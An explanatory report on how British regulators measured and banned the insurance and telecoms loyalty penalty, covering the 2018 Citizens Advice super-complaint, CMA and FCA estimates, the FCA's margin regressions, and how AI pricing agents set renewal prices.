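# How regulators detected and banned loyalty penalty pricing, and what that means for pricing agents

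## What a loyalty penalty is and what a pricing agent does

A loyalty penalty is the extra that a long-standing customer pays compared with a new customer who costs the same to serve. It occurs mostly in services with contracts that renew or roll over, such as insurance, energy, broadband and mobile phone plans. Sellers offer new customers a low price, then move them to a higher one if they do nothing when their first term ends. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about the practice to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA replied in *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018) that the penalty could total around £4 billion a year across five markets. Since then, regulators in Britain and Ireland have banned loyalty penalties in some markets and tried milder remedies in others.

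The penalty takes different forms. In energy, the price tends to jump once, when the introductory deal ends. In broadband, customers on old tariffs pay more than newcomers for a similar service, a pattern the CMA called legacy pricing. Insurers practised price walking, raising a customer's price at each renewal by more than the cost of serving them had risen. In all three markets, the price depends on tenure, which is how long a customer has been with the same provider, usually counted in renewals or years.

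### Telling a penalty from a rise in cost

A higher price at renewal is a loyalty penalty only if the margin, which is the price minus the expected cost of serving that customer, has also risen. In insurance the main cost is expected claims, the average payout the insurer predicts for a person with that car or home and that history. A driver who has just had an accident costs more to insure, and the premium may rise for that reason alone. If the price and the expected cost both rise by £60, the margin is unchanged and there is no penalty.

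The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, used this distinction in its work. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of a study of home and motor insurance, found that many firms sold to new customers at a discount, recovered the loss at renewal, and then kept increasing the margin. When the FCA later proposed to ban the practice, it still allowed firms to raise a renewal price in line with changes in the customer's risk.

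Average prices can also hide a penalty. Before the British ban took effect in 2022, new motor customers paid about £21 more than existing ones, but renewing drivers were much cheaper to insure. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) concluded that long-standing drivers had been overpaying relative to their risk.

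Economists treat the loyalty penalty as a case of price discrimination. *Economic Research on Loyalty Price Discrimination* (Heidhues, Johnen and Rauber, 2020), a survey of theory that the CMA commissioned, uses the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a firm discriminates when the ratio of two prices differs from the ratio of the corresponding marginal costs (the cost of supplying one more unit). A seller that can guess which customers have a higher willingness to pay, meaning the highest price at which they would still buy or renew, has a reason to charge them more.

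*Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives three conditions for price discrimination to work: the seller can tell customers apart, the seller has enough market power to charge above marginal cost, and customers who got the low price cannot resell to those who did not. Insurance renewals meet all three. The insurer knows who is renewing, customers' reluctance to switch gives it market power, and nobody can resell a motor policy.

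Textbooks divide price discrimination into three degrees. In first-degree discrimination, each buyer pays the most they are willing to pay, which is more a theoretical benchmark than a practice. Second-degree discrimination varies the price with the quantity, as when a large box of popcorn costs less per gram. Third-degree discrimination sets different prices for different groups, such as students. Pricing by tenure is third-degree discrimination because it groups customers by how many years they have been with the seller. As the seller adds more data, the groups shrink and the result approaches personalised pricing, in which the seller sets a price for one customer using data about that customer.

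### A worked example

Suppose every customer costs an insurer £200 a year to serve. A new customer pays £170 and a renewing customer pays £230. The insurer loses £30 in the first year and earns it back in the second, so it breaks even on anyone who stays for two years. Each later renewal adds £30 of profit. Over five years, a customer who stays pays £1,090, while one who moves to an identical rival every year pays £850.

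| | First year | Next four years | Five-year total | Compared with cost of £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayer | £170 | 4 × £230 | £1,090 | £90 above |
| Yearly switcher | £170 | 4 × £170 | £850 | £150 below |

In practice, price walking spreads the increase over several renewals, but the accounting is the same. The stayer pays £240 more than the switcher. Only £90 of that is above cost, and the other £150 is the switcher's discount below cost. If insurers in this market serve five stayers for every three yearly switchers, the surplus on the stayers (5 × £90) covers the loss on the switchers (3 × £150).

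So the price gap overstates the harm to the stayer. If everybody paid £200, the stayer would save £90 over five years, not £240. Heidhues and colleagues made this criticism of the 2018 complaint, which measured harm by the gap between old and new customers' prices. The £60 gap at each renewal is still the loyalty penalty as defined above, but how much the stayer would save without it depends on what the single price would be.

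### Why inertia pays, and who gets the money

The £230 price works only because enough customers fail to leave. Few of them stay out of loyalty. The CMA found that some wrongly believe staying will pay off in the end, some do not know how much they could save, and others have more pressing things to think about. Heidhues and colleagues also cite evidence that customers who paid extra for a contract they could cancel every month were 17% more likely to be enrolled after a year than customers on annual contracts, which suggests that many had overestimated how readily they would cancel. Making it easier to leave has a limited effect. The strongest intervention in trials by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, involved finding a better deal for customers on default tariffs and making switching almost as easy as possible, but 70% still did not switch.

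Inert customers are therefore valuable, and firms compete to sign them up. Heidhues and colleagues show the effect with a two-period model. The service costs £50 per period to provide. Half of the customers can switch for free, while switching costs the inert half £40 in money or effort. In the second period, a firm charges its existing customers £90, which is the rival price of £50 plus the £40 that inert customers will pay to avoid switching. The other customers leave, so each new customer is worth an expected £20 in future profit. Competition lowers the opening price by that amount, from £50 to £30, and firms make no profit overall. Over both periods, inert customers pay £120 and switchers pay £80 for a service that costs £100 to provide.

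Economists call this a waterbed effect, because raising prices in one place lowers them in another. The effect is complete when competition returns all of the later gain to new customers, but there are good reasons to expect less than that. Sometimes the opening price can't fall far enough. If the cost were £20 instead of £50 and all customers faced the £40 switching cost, the same reasoning would give an opening price of minus £20, and a firm that paid people to sign up would attract many who only wanted the money. Low opening prices also attract the most alert shoppers, who will leave before the firm recovers its discount, so firms are more cautious about cutting prices. Firms also spend some of the gain on advertising and commissions instead of lower prices.

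Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Inaction*, put the link between inertia and discounts into a formula. In their model a share λ of customers becomes passive after one period and pays the maximum renewal price K, with costs set to zero so that price and margin are the same thing. Firms discount next period's money by a factor δ. The average new-customer price is then lower than it would be without passive customers by

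δλK / (2 − λ).

The opening discount is larger when more customers are passive. With δ close to 1, it is about a third of K when half of the customers are passive and about two thirds of K when 80% are.

### For and against the new-customer discount

Introductory discounts save new customers money, and the CMA accepted that they also encourage people to shop around and help new firms enter the market. A firm that can set a separate price for new customers can compete for a rival's customers without cutting prices for its existing ones, so price discrimination can increase competition. The FCA noted that low opening prices may let people buy insurance they could not otherwise afford.

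But customers who stay with a provider pay for the discounts that new customers get, and they often have less money to spare. Heidhues and colleagues report survey figures for home and motor insurance in which 44% of people on low incomes shopped around little or not at all, compared with 15% of those on high incomes. In broadband, however, vulnerable customers were about as likely as others to be past their minimum term.

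The system also wastes effort and money. The FCA used a consumer survey to value the time and trouble of searching and switching at £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor. At about £40 a switch, the yearly switcher in the worked example puts £160 worth of effort into four switches to save £240. Firms also spend money on advertising, commissions and processing to attract new business. The FCA estimated that this costs £2.3 billion a year across the two markets, which all customers pay for through higher prices. Some switching pushes firms to compete, but switching to an identical product every year just to avoid the renewal price is mostly waste.

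Much of the disagreement depends on whether customers who stay know what they are paying. In the standard models, a discount and a penalty are the same stream of payments under two names, so the mathematics gives no reason to call one healthy and the other harmful. Heidhues and colleagues cautiously suggest that the penalty deserves most concern when customers do not see it coming. The FCA reached a similar view by looking at competition. Rivals have a reason to make offers to customers who knowingly pay more to avoid hassle, because a good enough offer will still persuade them to move. But a discount cannot win over a customer who believes that £230 is already a good price and so never looks at other offers.

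Theory predicts fairly clearly that a ban on the penalty should raise prices for new customers. If competition held the single price at cost in the worked example, new customers would pay £30 more and renewing customers £30 less, and the yearly switcher would lose £150 over five years. The price could settle higher still, because a firm that wanted to undercut its rivals would have to give the same cut to all its existing customers. Coen and colleagues derive the rise formally and predict that it will be largest for the groups with the most passive customers, because firms had offered those groups the largest discounts to recruit them. Chan and colleagues found that new-customer prices did rise after the British insurance ban. Theory is less clear about the effect on the average price across old and new customers, which depends on whether the discounts had been strengthening competition or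 the stayers' lack of awareness had been weakening it.

### Three kinds of pricing agent

A pricing agent is an AI system that sets, recommends or negotiates prices with little human review of each one. These systems arrive at prices in quite different ways.

The oldest kind of pricing agent is a model that scores customers. Insurers were using such models widely when the FCA examined them in 2019. A retention model estimates how many customers would renew at each possible price. A lifetime value model adds up the income the firm expects from a customer over the years, including from add-ons, and subtracts the costs. Pricing models used anything from under 50 to over 400 pieces of information. To set the final price or the margin, firms used details such as the customer's web browser, the time of day and, for home insurance, where the customer shopped.

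Suppose a model scores two customers on how likely they are to renew. Each costs £200 to serve and has a 90% chance of renewing at £230, so the expected margin on each is £27. At £250, the model predicts an 80% chance of renewal for the first customer, for an expected margin of £40, and a 40% chance for the second, for £20. A firm that maximises this year's margin will quote the first customer £250 and the second £230.

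A second kind of agent learns by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. Its designers choose a reward, such as profit over one or several years, instead of supplying a forecast of how customers will respond. The program quotes prices, records what each one earned, and shifts towards the prices that earned more. Insurers already did something similar by hand. The FCA found that they continuously tested small price changes to see how many customers bought or renewed, and used the results to update their models. A trial-and-error system does this automatically, and what it has learned may exist only as a large set of numerical settings that no person wrote.

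The third kind is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce replies, which talks to the buyer and can haggle. Call-centre staff did similar work before it. The FCA reported that at some insurers, a customer who rang to complain about a renewal quote could get a discount that a computer calculated from the premium, the number of products held and the customer's lifetime value. One firm counted customer retention towards its staff's performance objectives. None of the renewal documents the FCA reviewed mentioned that the price was negotiable, so the discount went to people who thought to ask. When a language model does the selling, the final price can depend on anything the buyer types, such as a rival's quote or a remark about having no time to shop around.

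How, then, did British and Irish regulators find the loyalty penalty, prove that it did not reflect a difference in cost, and stop it? Would the same methods work on a pricing agent, including one that learned to set prices by trial and error or one that negotiates them in conversation?

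## The 2018 complaint that measured the penalty in five British markets

Citizens Advice's 2018 complaint was a super-complaint, which obliges a regulator to respond. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer organisations that the government has designated can complain that a feature of a UK market "is or appears to be significantly harming the interests of consumers". The CMA's *‘Loyalty penalty’ super-complaint* case page explains that the CMA then has 90 days to announce how it will deal with the complaint. Citizens Advice had used the power three times before. Its 2005 complaint about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold alongside loans, helped bring about at least £32.2 billion in refunds and compensation.

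The CMA received a complaint from Citizens Advice on 28 September 2018. The complaint covered mobile phones, broadband, home insurance, mortgages and savings accounts. In *Excessive prices for disengaged consumers*, Citizens Advice argued that customers who stayed with their provider paid far more than new customers, that many didn't know it, and that older, poorer and less educated customers were more likely to be paying the higher prices. It put the cost at £4.1 billion a year and said that eight in ten people were paying significantly more in at least one of the five markets.

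The charity also announced an average penalty of £877 a year. This matches the sum of its estimates for one customer in each market: £264 for mobile, £113 for broadband, £48 for savings, £439 for mortgages and £13 for insurance, the lowest of its insurance figures. The total therefore applies to someone who pays the penalty in all five markets at once. Few people can have done so, since the charity estimated that only 1.2 million paid it on a mortgage.

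### How both totals came to about £4 billion

The estimates for most of the markets came from multiplying a number of customers by an average price gap. Citizens Advice took its customer numbers largely from a survey of 3,030 adults responsible for household bills, but used Bank of England survey data for mortgages. For the price gaps, it used advertised prices and published FCA data. The CMA, with 90 days to reply, mostly compared existing estimates and chose the best available one for each market. It kept the charity's figures for savings and home insurance and replaced the other three, using data from the FCA and from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

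| Market | Citizens Advice | CMA's choice | What the CMA's choice compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile with handset | £473m | £330m | Price after the minimum term, with and without an average handset charge |
| Broadband | £1,280m | £990m | Average spending after and during the minimum term |
| Savings | £1,136m | £1,136m | Interest on accounts under two years old and over five years old |
| Home insurance | £709m | £709m | Renewal price and new-customer price |
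| Mortgages | £527m | £800m | Rate after the introductory deal and a new two-year fixed rate |
| Total | £4,125m | £3,965m | |

The agreement between the totals is weaker confirmation than it looks. The CMA took nearly half of its £4 billion unchanged from the charity's estimates. In the other three markets, it cut the mobile and broadband figures by a combined £433 million and raised the mortgage figure by £273 million, so the corrections largely cancelled out.

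### What counts as the comparison price

The firmest figure was for mortgages. The FCA used lenders' transaction records to identify borrowers who had spent at least six months on a reversion rate, the rate that applies once an introductory deal ends. It excluded those who had little left to repay or were near the end of their term, then matched each remaining borrower with the most popular two-year fixed deal they were eligible for at the same lender. About half would have saved money by switching deals, which meant that 800,000 people were overpaying by about £1,000 a year. However, the CMA's *Loyalty penalty update* of December 2020 put the saving at only £100 a year after the first two years.

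The broadband estimate used a more reliable customer count than price gap. Providers' records showed that 8.7 million customers were out of contract, meaning past the minimum term of their deal, while the charity's survey had suggested more than 11 million. The CMA multiplied 4.4 million customers with broadband and a landline by a £72 gap, and 4.3 million who also had pay TV by a £156 gap. But these were gaps in average spending, and out-of-contract customers may have spent more because they bought bigger TV packages. Ofcom considered the figures without TV more reliable and said they pointed to a penalty of about £675 million, a third less than the CMA's estimate.

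The share of customers found to be overpaying depended on the price used for comparison. In a set of about 10,000 household bills from a price-checking website, 46% of customers were paying more than the standard list price for the same service, and 81% were paying more than the promotional price for new customers. The CMA warned that the sample was self-reported and unrepresentative, so the percentages are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

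Comparing average mobile bills would have hidden the penalty, because customers on handset contracts spent 27% less out of contract than in contract. Some providers removed the handset charge automatically when the phone was paid off, and recent contracts tended to come with more expensive phones and more data. Customers lost out when their provider kept charging for a phone they had already paid for, so the right comparison was a tariff without a phone. Citizens Advice counted 4 million customers being overcharged this way. The CMA found this implausible because Ofcom's data from providers showed only 3.7 million handset customers past their minimum term, including many who no longer paid for the phone. Ofcom's own face-to-face survey suggested 1.5 million.

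The savings estimate used interest rates from 21 providers, but the rates dated from 2013. It also left out accounts between two and five years old and did not allow for every difference between types of account.

The penalty was hardest to measure in home insurance. Citizens Advice asked people how long they had held their policy and combined their answers with older FCA data on price increases at a limited number of insurers. It estimated an average penalty of £57 a year for 12.4 million households, but it compared prices rather than margins, so some or all of the gap could have reflected differences in expected claims. By then, the FCA had done an initial analysis of margins at 18 firms and found that they rose substantially with customer tenure, which suggested that the penalty was real, though its size was uncertain.

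The CMA drew on these difficulties to advise regulators on later studies. It said they should use the prices people pay, compare like with like, and choose a comparison price that includes any connection fee and that a loyal customer could realistically get. They should take tenure and prices from firms' records, because people misremember both, and use surveys to learn who the customers are and why they stay. The CMA also accepted that its £4 billion figure was a sum of price gaps, not an estimate of what customers would save if the gaps closed.

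### Whether older, poorer and ill customers paid more

In the surveys, older people and those in poor health fairly consistently stayed longer with their providers. Among people with home insurance, 43% of those aged 65 or over had been with the same provider for at least ten years, compared with 16% of all adults. The share was 37% among people with a long-term physical or mental health condition and 12% among those without one. Age may explain some of the health gap, since illness is more common among older people. In telecoms, 51% of people on low incomes said they shopped around little or not at all, compared with 31% of people on high incomes.

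None of this measured what customers paid. Someone who has been a customer for ten years may have haggled every year, or may have an old deal that is still cheap. The CMA concluded that vulnerable customers might be more likely to pay a penalty, but it could not establish from the evidence whether they were, or whether they paid more than others. This was much more cautious than the charity's claim that the penalty fell disproportionately on vulnerable customers.

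Home insurers, however, earned lower margins on unemployed renters, people with low credit scores and private renters with children, all of whom tended to have been with their insurer for less time. A remedy that raised prices for new customers could therefore cost some poorer households money.

Ofcom's later broadband review found that vulnerable out-of-contract customers paid less on average than other out-of-contract customers, though they tended to stay out of contract for longer. The review had limited data on vulnerability. According to the CMA's *Loyalty Penalty Update* (January 2020), only three providers knew their customers' ages. Providers had recorded 1% of customers as disabled, while 21% of people in a national survey described themselves as disabled.

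### What the CMA recommended and what each market got

The CMA replied on 19 December 2018, eight days before its deadline. It decided against a full market study of its own, reasoning that the FCA and Ofcom could act sooner through work they already had under way. It made eight recommendations that applied across markets:

1. Use existing powers more boldly against harmful business practices.
2. Change the law where necessary, and let the CMA seek substantial fines.
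3. Publish the size of the penalty in key markets, supplier by supplier.
4. Give advice organisations and other intermediaries a larger part in helping people switch.
5. Press ahead with "smart data", services that use customers' data to help them find better deals.
6. Share evidence on which prompts to customers work.
7. Consider price caps or limits on price gaps where there is clear harm, particularly to vulnerable people.
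8. Find out whether firms' price data could be matched to a large, regular survey, to show who pays.

Separate recommendations went to the regulator of each market, with quite different results.

| Market | Recommendation, December 2018 | Position in January 2020 | Position in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Consider limits on price walking | FCA weighing remedies, including a ban | FCA consulting on a ban |
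| Mobile | Move customers to a fairer tariff after the minimum term | Voluntary promises from every major provider except Three | Promises in force, Three still outside |
| Broadband | Consider price limits and caps for vulnerable people | Voluntary promises from the biggest providers | Further promises, most of them in force |
| Savings | Test the planned Basic Savings Rate and consider a price floor if it fails | FCA proposing a single interest rate | FCA work stopped |
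| Mortgages | Find out why people who could switch do not | Research finished | Consultation on remedies still to come |

The FCA came close to imposing a price rule on savings accounts, where long-standing customers pay the penalty through lower interest. It proposed that, from April 2021, each firm set a single rate for its easy-access accounts and publish it alongside its best introductory rate. The FCA then abandoned the work, citing the pandemic and the fall in interest rates, which had narrowed the gap between new and old accounts. The best rates on the market were by then about 0.6% to 0.7%, so even an old account that paid nothing cost its holder no more than £7 a year for each £1,000 saved. The decision was therefore reasonable, but it depended on rates staying low. The CMA urged the FCA to keep watching the market, and in 2022 Citizens Advice's *One-in-seven customers still paying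 the loyalty penalty despite cost-of-living crisis* reported that the work was still on hold.

The FCA found that competition worked well in the mortgage market. More than three quarters of borrowers took a new deal within six months of moving onto a reversion rate. Each lender also charged the same standard variable rate to all its customers whose introductory deals had ended, so there was no price walking to ban. A rule against the gap between introductory and standard variable rates would have threatened the cheap introductory deals that most borrowers used.

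That left two much smaller groups. About 30,000 borrowers would have gained from switching but could not, mainly because lending criteria had tightened since they took out their loans. The FCA relaxed the affordability checks for these "mortgage prisoners". The other 800,000 could switch but did not. The FCA's research found that they lacked time, feared the application process or, in many cases, were fairly content with their current deal. There is more reason to help customers who fear the process than those who are content. The FCA said it expected to consult on remedies if the pandemic allowed. Citizens Advice replied that encouraging these customers to switch was not an adequate remedy.

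### The anti-virus cases

In November 2018 the CMA also opened an investigation into a market outside the five, anti-virus software, which firms sold on yearly subscriptions that renewed automatically. It asked whether customers had expressly agreed to renewal and could easily prevent it, whether advertised discounts were genuine, whether contract terms were fair, and whether people who no longer wanted the product should get refunds. It did not ask whether the renewal price itself was too high.

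The CMA wanted research that Norton, a leading supplier, had done on how customers responded to website information about renewal and pricing. Norton refused to hand over some information, and the CMA took it to court, as SCL's *CMA takes court action against Norton for withholding information in auto-renewing investigation* (2021) describes.

Both main cases ended in settlements. McAfee already gave a full refund to customers who asked within 60 days of a renewal payment. The CMA's *McAfee Undertaking* added a refund in proportion to the time left, available until the end of the subscription's second-to-last month. McAfee admitted no wrongdoing. Norton agreed to similar refunds in June 2021, and the CMA dropped its legal action, according to LBC's *Legal action against Norton dropped after firm agrees to extend refund rights*. At that time, the CMA could not fine firms directly for breaking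 consumer law. It then wrote to other anti-virus companies asking them to review their renewal terms.

### The revised total

By December 2020 the FCA and Ofcom had made new estimates, and the CMA added them up. More than 28 million customers were paying a combined penalty of £3.4 billion a year, though the count may include some people more than once. The drop from £4 billion is not evidence that the penalty shrank, because the methods had changed. The insurance figure, £1.2 billion, now included motor policies and was based on comparing what people paid with the average premium for their risk. The broadband figure fell to just under £500 million, about half the 2018 estimate, after Ofcom collected records on over 20 million customers and compared each price with the average for the same service from the same provider.

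No later official total appears to exist, and Citizens Advice was still quoting the £3.4 billion in 2022. The CMA had recommended a yearly report on each supplier, which could have kept the figure up to date. But the joint scorecards that the regulators published in January 2020 gave price gaps only for energy, which was not one of the five markets.

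## How the UK regulator found price walking in insurance records

In October 2018, shortly after the super-complaint, the FCA published a thematic review (a check on how firms across an industry handle one issue) of home insurance. It found that long-standing customers generally paid much more than newer ones, and that insurers earned different margins on people who cost the same to insure and serve. *Which direction is the FCA walking* (2018), a briefing from Oxera, a consultancy that advises insurers, noted that the FCA also found some firms' governance of pricing inadequate. The FCA wrote to chief executives about this and opened a full market study the same month. At the launch, the FCA said it chose home and motor insurance because both markets combined personalised pricing with separate pricing of renewals.

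The FCA's launch document included a chart of profit margins by tenure, calculated from aggregated data. These data could not show whether a ten-year customer and a new one were otherwise alike, or whether firms had raised the margin on the same people over time. To answer those questions, the FCA needed records of individual policies. Its *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Interim Report Annex 1* (2019) describes how it obtained and used them.

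### The data request

The FCA collected records from 24 insurers and price-setting intermediaries (firms, such as brokers, that sell other companies' insurance). The insurers among them wrote 76% of premiums in one of the two markets and 91% in the other, but the FCA's documents are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which market.

Each firm drew a random 3% of the customers it had on 1 July of every year from 2014 to 2018, or about 15% in all. For each customer drawn, it supplied one row of data for every year they had held the policy. The FCA had firms sample separately from each "book of business", a set of policies that a firm manages together, so that the data would cover different pricing strategies. It ended up with 6.8 million rows on 2.2 million home policies and 10.1 million rows on 3.8 million motor policies.

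| What firms supplied | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Premium, excluding tax, fees and add-ons | The price of the insurance itself |
| Expected claims cost when the policy was sold | Separates a higher price from a higher risk |
| Start and end dates | Give the customer's tenure |
| Sales channel | Allows like-for-like comparison of direct and intermediated sales |
| Automatic renewal, discounts, age, postcode | Other possible reasons for a higher margin |
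| Information on pricing models and strategies | Shows how firms chose the margin |

The FCA also collected renewal letters, contract terms and six years of accounts. According to the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Interim Report Annex 2* (2019), many firms did not track their financial performance by brand or sales channel, so the FCA could not use the accounts to compare profits across them.

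Insurance has no industry-wide policy number, and firms differed on when a renewed policy counted as the same one, so the FCA had to work out with each firm how to follow a customer from year to year. The sample also over-represented long-standing customers, because they stayed in it while others dropped out. Before estimating how many people paid a given margin, the FCA removed rows at random until each firm's mix of customer tenures matched its actual mix.

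### Measuring the margin

The FCA expressed the margin as a share of the premium and deducted only expected claims:

customer margin = (premium − expected claims cost) / premium

A £100 policy with expected claims of £76 has a customer margin of 24%. The other £24 has to cover staff, marketing and commission before any of it becomes profit. New customers cost more to recruit, so deducting those expenses would probably have widened the gap in margins between new and existing customers.

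The test was possible because an insurer has to estimate the expected claims cost to price a policy. That estimate summarises what the firm knows about the risk in a single figure in pounds. Firms typically calculated risk in one model and chose the margin in another, so the FCA could subtract the firm's own risk figure from the price without having to predict claims itself. This also made it hard for an insurer to complain that the regulator had misjudged its customers' risk. Actual claims would have been a poor substitute, because a customer who happened not to claim that year would have looked extremely profitable.

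Some insurers had not kept their old estimates, so the FCA asked them to rerun their historical models on historical data or find another suitable approximation. Pure intermediaries generally had no access to expected claims, so they supplied the net price the insurer had charged them. The FCA left them out of its main statistical analysis.

Relying on firms' own risk estimates also meant that the FCA could miss some loyalty penalties. The market study examined how firms set margins, but not how they assessed risk. If an insurer had inflated the expected claims of its loyal customers, the FCA's calculation would have treated the extra charge as a cost.

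### Comparing new and long-standing customers

On average, margins were much higher on policies that customers had held for more than ten years than on new ones. But long-standing customers also tend to be older, and more of them have policies that renew automatically. To separate tenure from these differences, the FCA used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Its main model, in words, was:

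margin = tenure + automatic renewal + policy type + age group + deprived area + insurer + year + unexplained remainder

Policy type applied only to home insurance. The model had a separate term for each year of tenure up to ten and another for anything longer, so the FCA did not have to assume that margins rose at a steady rate. It also had a term for each insurer, which let the FCA compare customers of the same company and rule out the possibility that loyal customers had simply picked expensive insurers. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Differential Pricing Review Technical Annex* also reports a regression analysis of the Irish market.

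In home insurance, the margin was 4 percentage points higher after one year than for a new customer, 23 points higher after five years and 32 points higher after more than ten. In motor insurance, it was 6, 17 and 24 points higher. For example, an insurer that expects £200 of claims charges £222 at a margin of 10%. If the margin rises by 24 points, to 34%, the price becomes £303.

| | Average margin, 2018 | Gap between new customers and those of over ten years | The same gap after controls |
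|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | 44% | 31 points | 35 points |
| Buildings and contents | 30% | 39 points | 34 points |
| Contents only | 57% | 33 points | 25 points |
| Motor | 24% | 21 points | 24 points |

The FCA then checked whether the result depended on its choice of controls. A firm that adds the same number of pounds to every policy earns a higher percentage on cheap ones, so the FCA also grouped policies by expected claims cost. With this grouping, the gap after ten years became 34 points in home and 22 in motor. When the FCA controlled for sales channel, the motor gap stayed at 24 points but the home gap fell to 27. That analysis used fewer than half of the home records because many didn't list the sales channel, so some of the fall may come from a different mix of firms.

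### Ruling out other explanations

Average margins could rise with tenure even if no firm ever raised a customer's margin, because customers on low margins might leave while those on high margins stayed. The FCA tested this by following people who joined in 2014 and comparing the margins of those who renewed each year with the margins of those who left. It found no strong evidence that low-margin customers were more likely to leave, either in this group or among people who joined in 2009. In its main report, however, the FCA said that customers on high margins were 3% more likely to renew, so this difference may have contributed a little to the rise.

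The FCA also tracked individual policies. Among customers who joined in 2014 and were still there in 2018, margins rose materially in every product, and almost all firms raised them in the early years. Margins rose more slowly for people who had joined in 2009, which suggests that firms did most of their price walking in the first five years. Margins followed a similar upward path for customers who joined in each year from 2014 to 2017, so the practice was not dying out. Trade bodies for insurers and brokers published their own pricing principles in May 2018, too late to affect most of these records.

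The pattern of margins rising with tenure was strong across the market, but it was not enough to prove that any single firm was discriminating. Chan and colleagues report that, after the ban, the FCA investigated firms whose margins still rose with tenure and accepted that some had explanations other than discrimination.

Together, all the factors in the main regression, including tenure, explained only 22% of the variation in home insurance margins and 12% in motor. Two people with the same tenure could pay very different margins, and the FCA's information on pricing models helped explain why.

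### How firms priced the likelihood of renewal

Firms told the FCA directly that they varied prices according to how likely a customer was to renew and how profitable that customer would be over time. Only one firm in the sample applied a uniform margin to all its business. Most of the others worked in roughly this order:

1. A risk model estimated the customer's expected claims, and the firm added its expenses.
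2. A retention model, or for new customers a conversion model, predicted the response to different prices.
3. Other models predicted whether the customer would buy add-ons or pay by instalments, both of which bring in extra income.
4. Many firms combined these predictions into a lifetime value for the customer.
5. The firm chose the margin that best served its goal, which might be profit, growth or keeping customers.
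6. Most firms then applied limits, such as a maximum margin.

To protect vulnerable customers, some firms capped the age or tenure that their optimisation models could take into account, and some switched off optimisation for customers above a certain age. The caps on tenure imply that those firms' models used it.

Price walking did not always require a sophisticated model. Insurers held very little information about customers on policies no longer sold to new customers, and some raised all those customers' prices by the same amount each year.

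A few firms told the FCA that they treated automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay, and at least one charged higher margins because of it. The data fit these accounts. In home insurance, customers whose policies renewed automatically were less likely to leave, and their margins were 11 points higher after the FCA controlled for other factors. In motor insurance, they were no less likely to leave, and the FCA found no statistically significant difference in margin in its main model.

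By asking how firms' pricing models worked, the FCA learned that firms were aiming margin increases at customers they expected to stay. Policy records alone would have shown only that margins rose with tenure.

### Six million policies and £1.2 billion

To count the customers who were paying too much, the FCA set thresholds based on the average margin for each product, which would cover the industry's existing costs and profits if everyone paid it. It called a margin high when the premium was at least 50% above the average for that customer's risk, and very high when the premium was at least double the average. In motor insurance, a £100 premium typically covers £76 of expected claims, so the high threshold for the same risk is a £150 premium, which gives a margin of (150 − 76) / 150, or 49%.

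| | High margin starts at | Policies above it, 2018 | Share among new customers | Share after more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | 63% | 0.5m | 10% | 55% |
| Buildings and contents | 53% | 2.3m | 5% | 60% |
| Contents only | 71% | 1.4m | 13% | 72% |
| Motor | 49% | 1.9m | 2% | 32% |

That makes 4.2 million home policies and 1.9 million motor policies. The FCA calculated that if their holders had paid the average margin, they would have saved £750 million on home insurance (roughly £180 per policy) and just over £500 million on motor insurance (roughly £260 per policy). The CMA later used the combined figure, £1.2 billion, in its revised total. The FCA usually referred to six million policyholders, but it had counted policies, so a person overpaying for both home and motor insurance may appear twice.

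The £1.2 billion is only a rough measure of the loyalty penalty. About a quarter of the home customers on high margins, and nearly half of the motor customers, had been with their insurer for less than four years. The figure also leaves out loyal customers who were paying, say, 40% above the average. The FCA said in September 2020 that only some of the £1.2 billion was due to harmful pricing practices.

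Insurance Times' *Firms have until January to feedback on the FCA's final proposals* lists average prices from the final report. New motor customers paid £285, while customers of more than five years paid £370. For buildings insurance, the prices were £130 and £238. These prices are easier to grasp than margins, but only the margin analysis can establish that differences in risk don't fully explain the gaps.

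### What surveys and test shopping could not have shown

London Economics, working with YouGov and Kudos Research, surveyed customers for the FCA about how they shopped and what they understood about prices. But customers do not know what their insurer expects their claims to cost, so no customer survey could have distinguished a loyalty penalty from a charge for higher risk. About a third of respondents assumed that price rises reflected higher insurance costs, and the survey alone could not have shown which of them, if any, were right.

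The FCA matched the survey answers to firms' records, so it could compare what 2,371 home customers and 5,108 motor customers said with the margins insurers earned on them. Insurers' margins were 6 points higher on home customers who showed little awareness of how insurers set prices than on other home customers. In motor, the difference was only 1 point.

The FCA concluded from this that firms were discriminating mainly by customers' awareness, the kind of price discrimination most likely to weaken competition. The evidence for that is reasonable in home insurance and weak in motor. Customers who knew they could get a better deal but didn't think it worth the hassle also paid more, with a median margin 14 points higher in home and 5 points higher in motor than customers who believed they already had one of the lowest prices. So at least some high-margin customers were making an informed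 choice.

Test shopping would have had a different problem, which is that testers cannot fake a history with an insurer. In a matched test, an auditor compares the prices offered to test customers who differ in one respect. Those customers can invent a different job or browse from a different device, but they cannot invent ten years of renewals, because the insurer already knows who its customers are. An auditor could instead have recruited real customers and compared their renewal letters with new-customer quotes from the same insurers. That would have revealed individual price gaps, but not whether the renewal price was above cost, whether the new-customer price was below it, or how many people across the market were affected.

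### The industry's objections

The most common defence was that firms raised renewal prices to recover the discounts they gave new customers. The FCA accepted that one year's margin can be misleading, because a customer on a high margin today may have paid very little in the first year. It set its thresholds high enough to let firms recover a typical discount over time. But many firms kept raising margins after they had recovered the discounts. The costs also did not even out across customers, because frequent switchers never paid the higher renewal prices.

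Firms also argued that they competed hardest for the customers they expected to be most profitable. If so, people likely to stay would get larger discounts at the start, as in the model by Coen and colleagues. The FCA found little evidence of this. Customers with low awareness did not appear to pay lower margins when they joined. The FCA called this an initial analysis and planned to look further.

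Insurers said some of the variation in margins arose because they phase in price increases. When a customer's expected claims jump, a firm may spread the increase over several years, which leaves the margin temporarily low or even negative. The FCA accepted this as one possible cause of negative margins, but this practice does not explain why average margins rose with tenure in every product.

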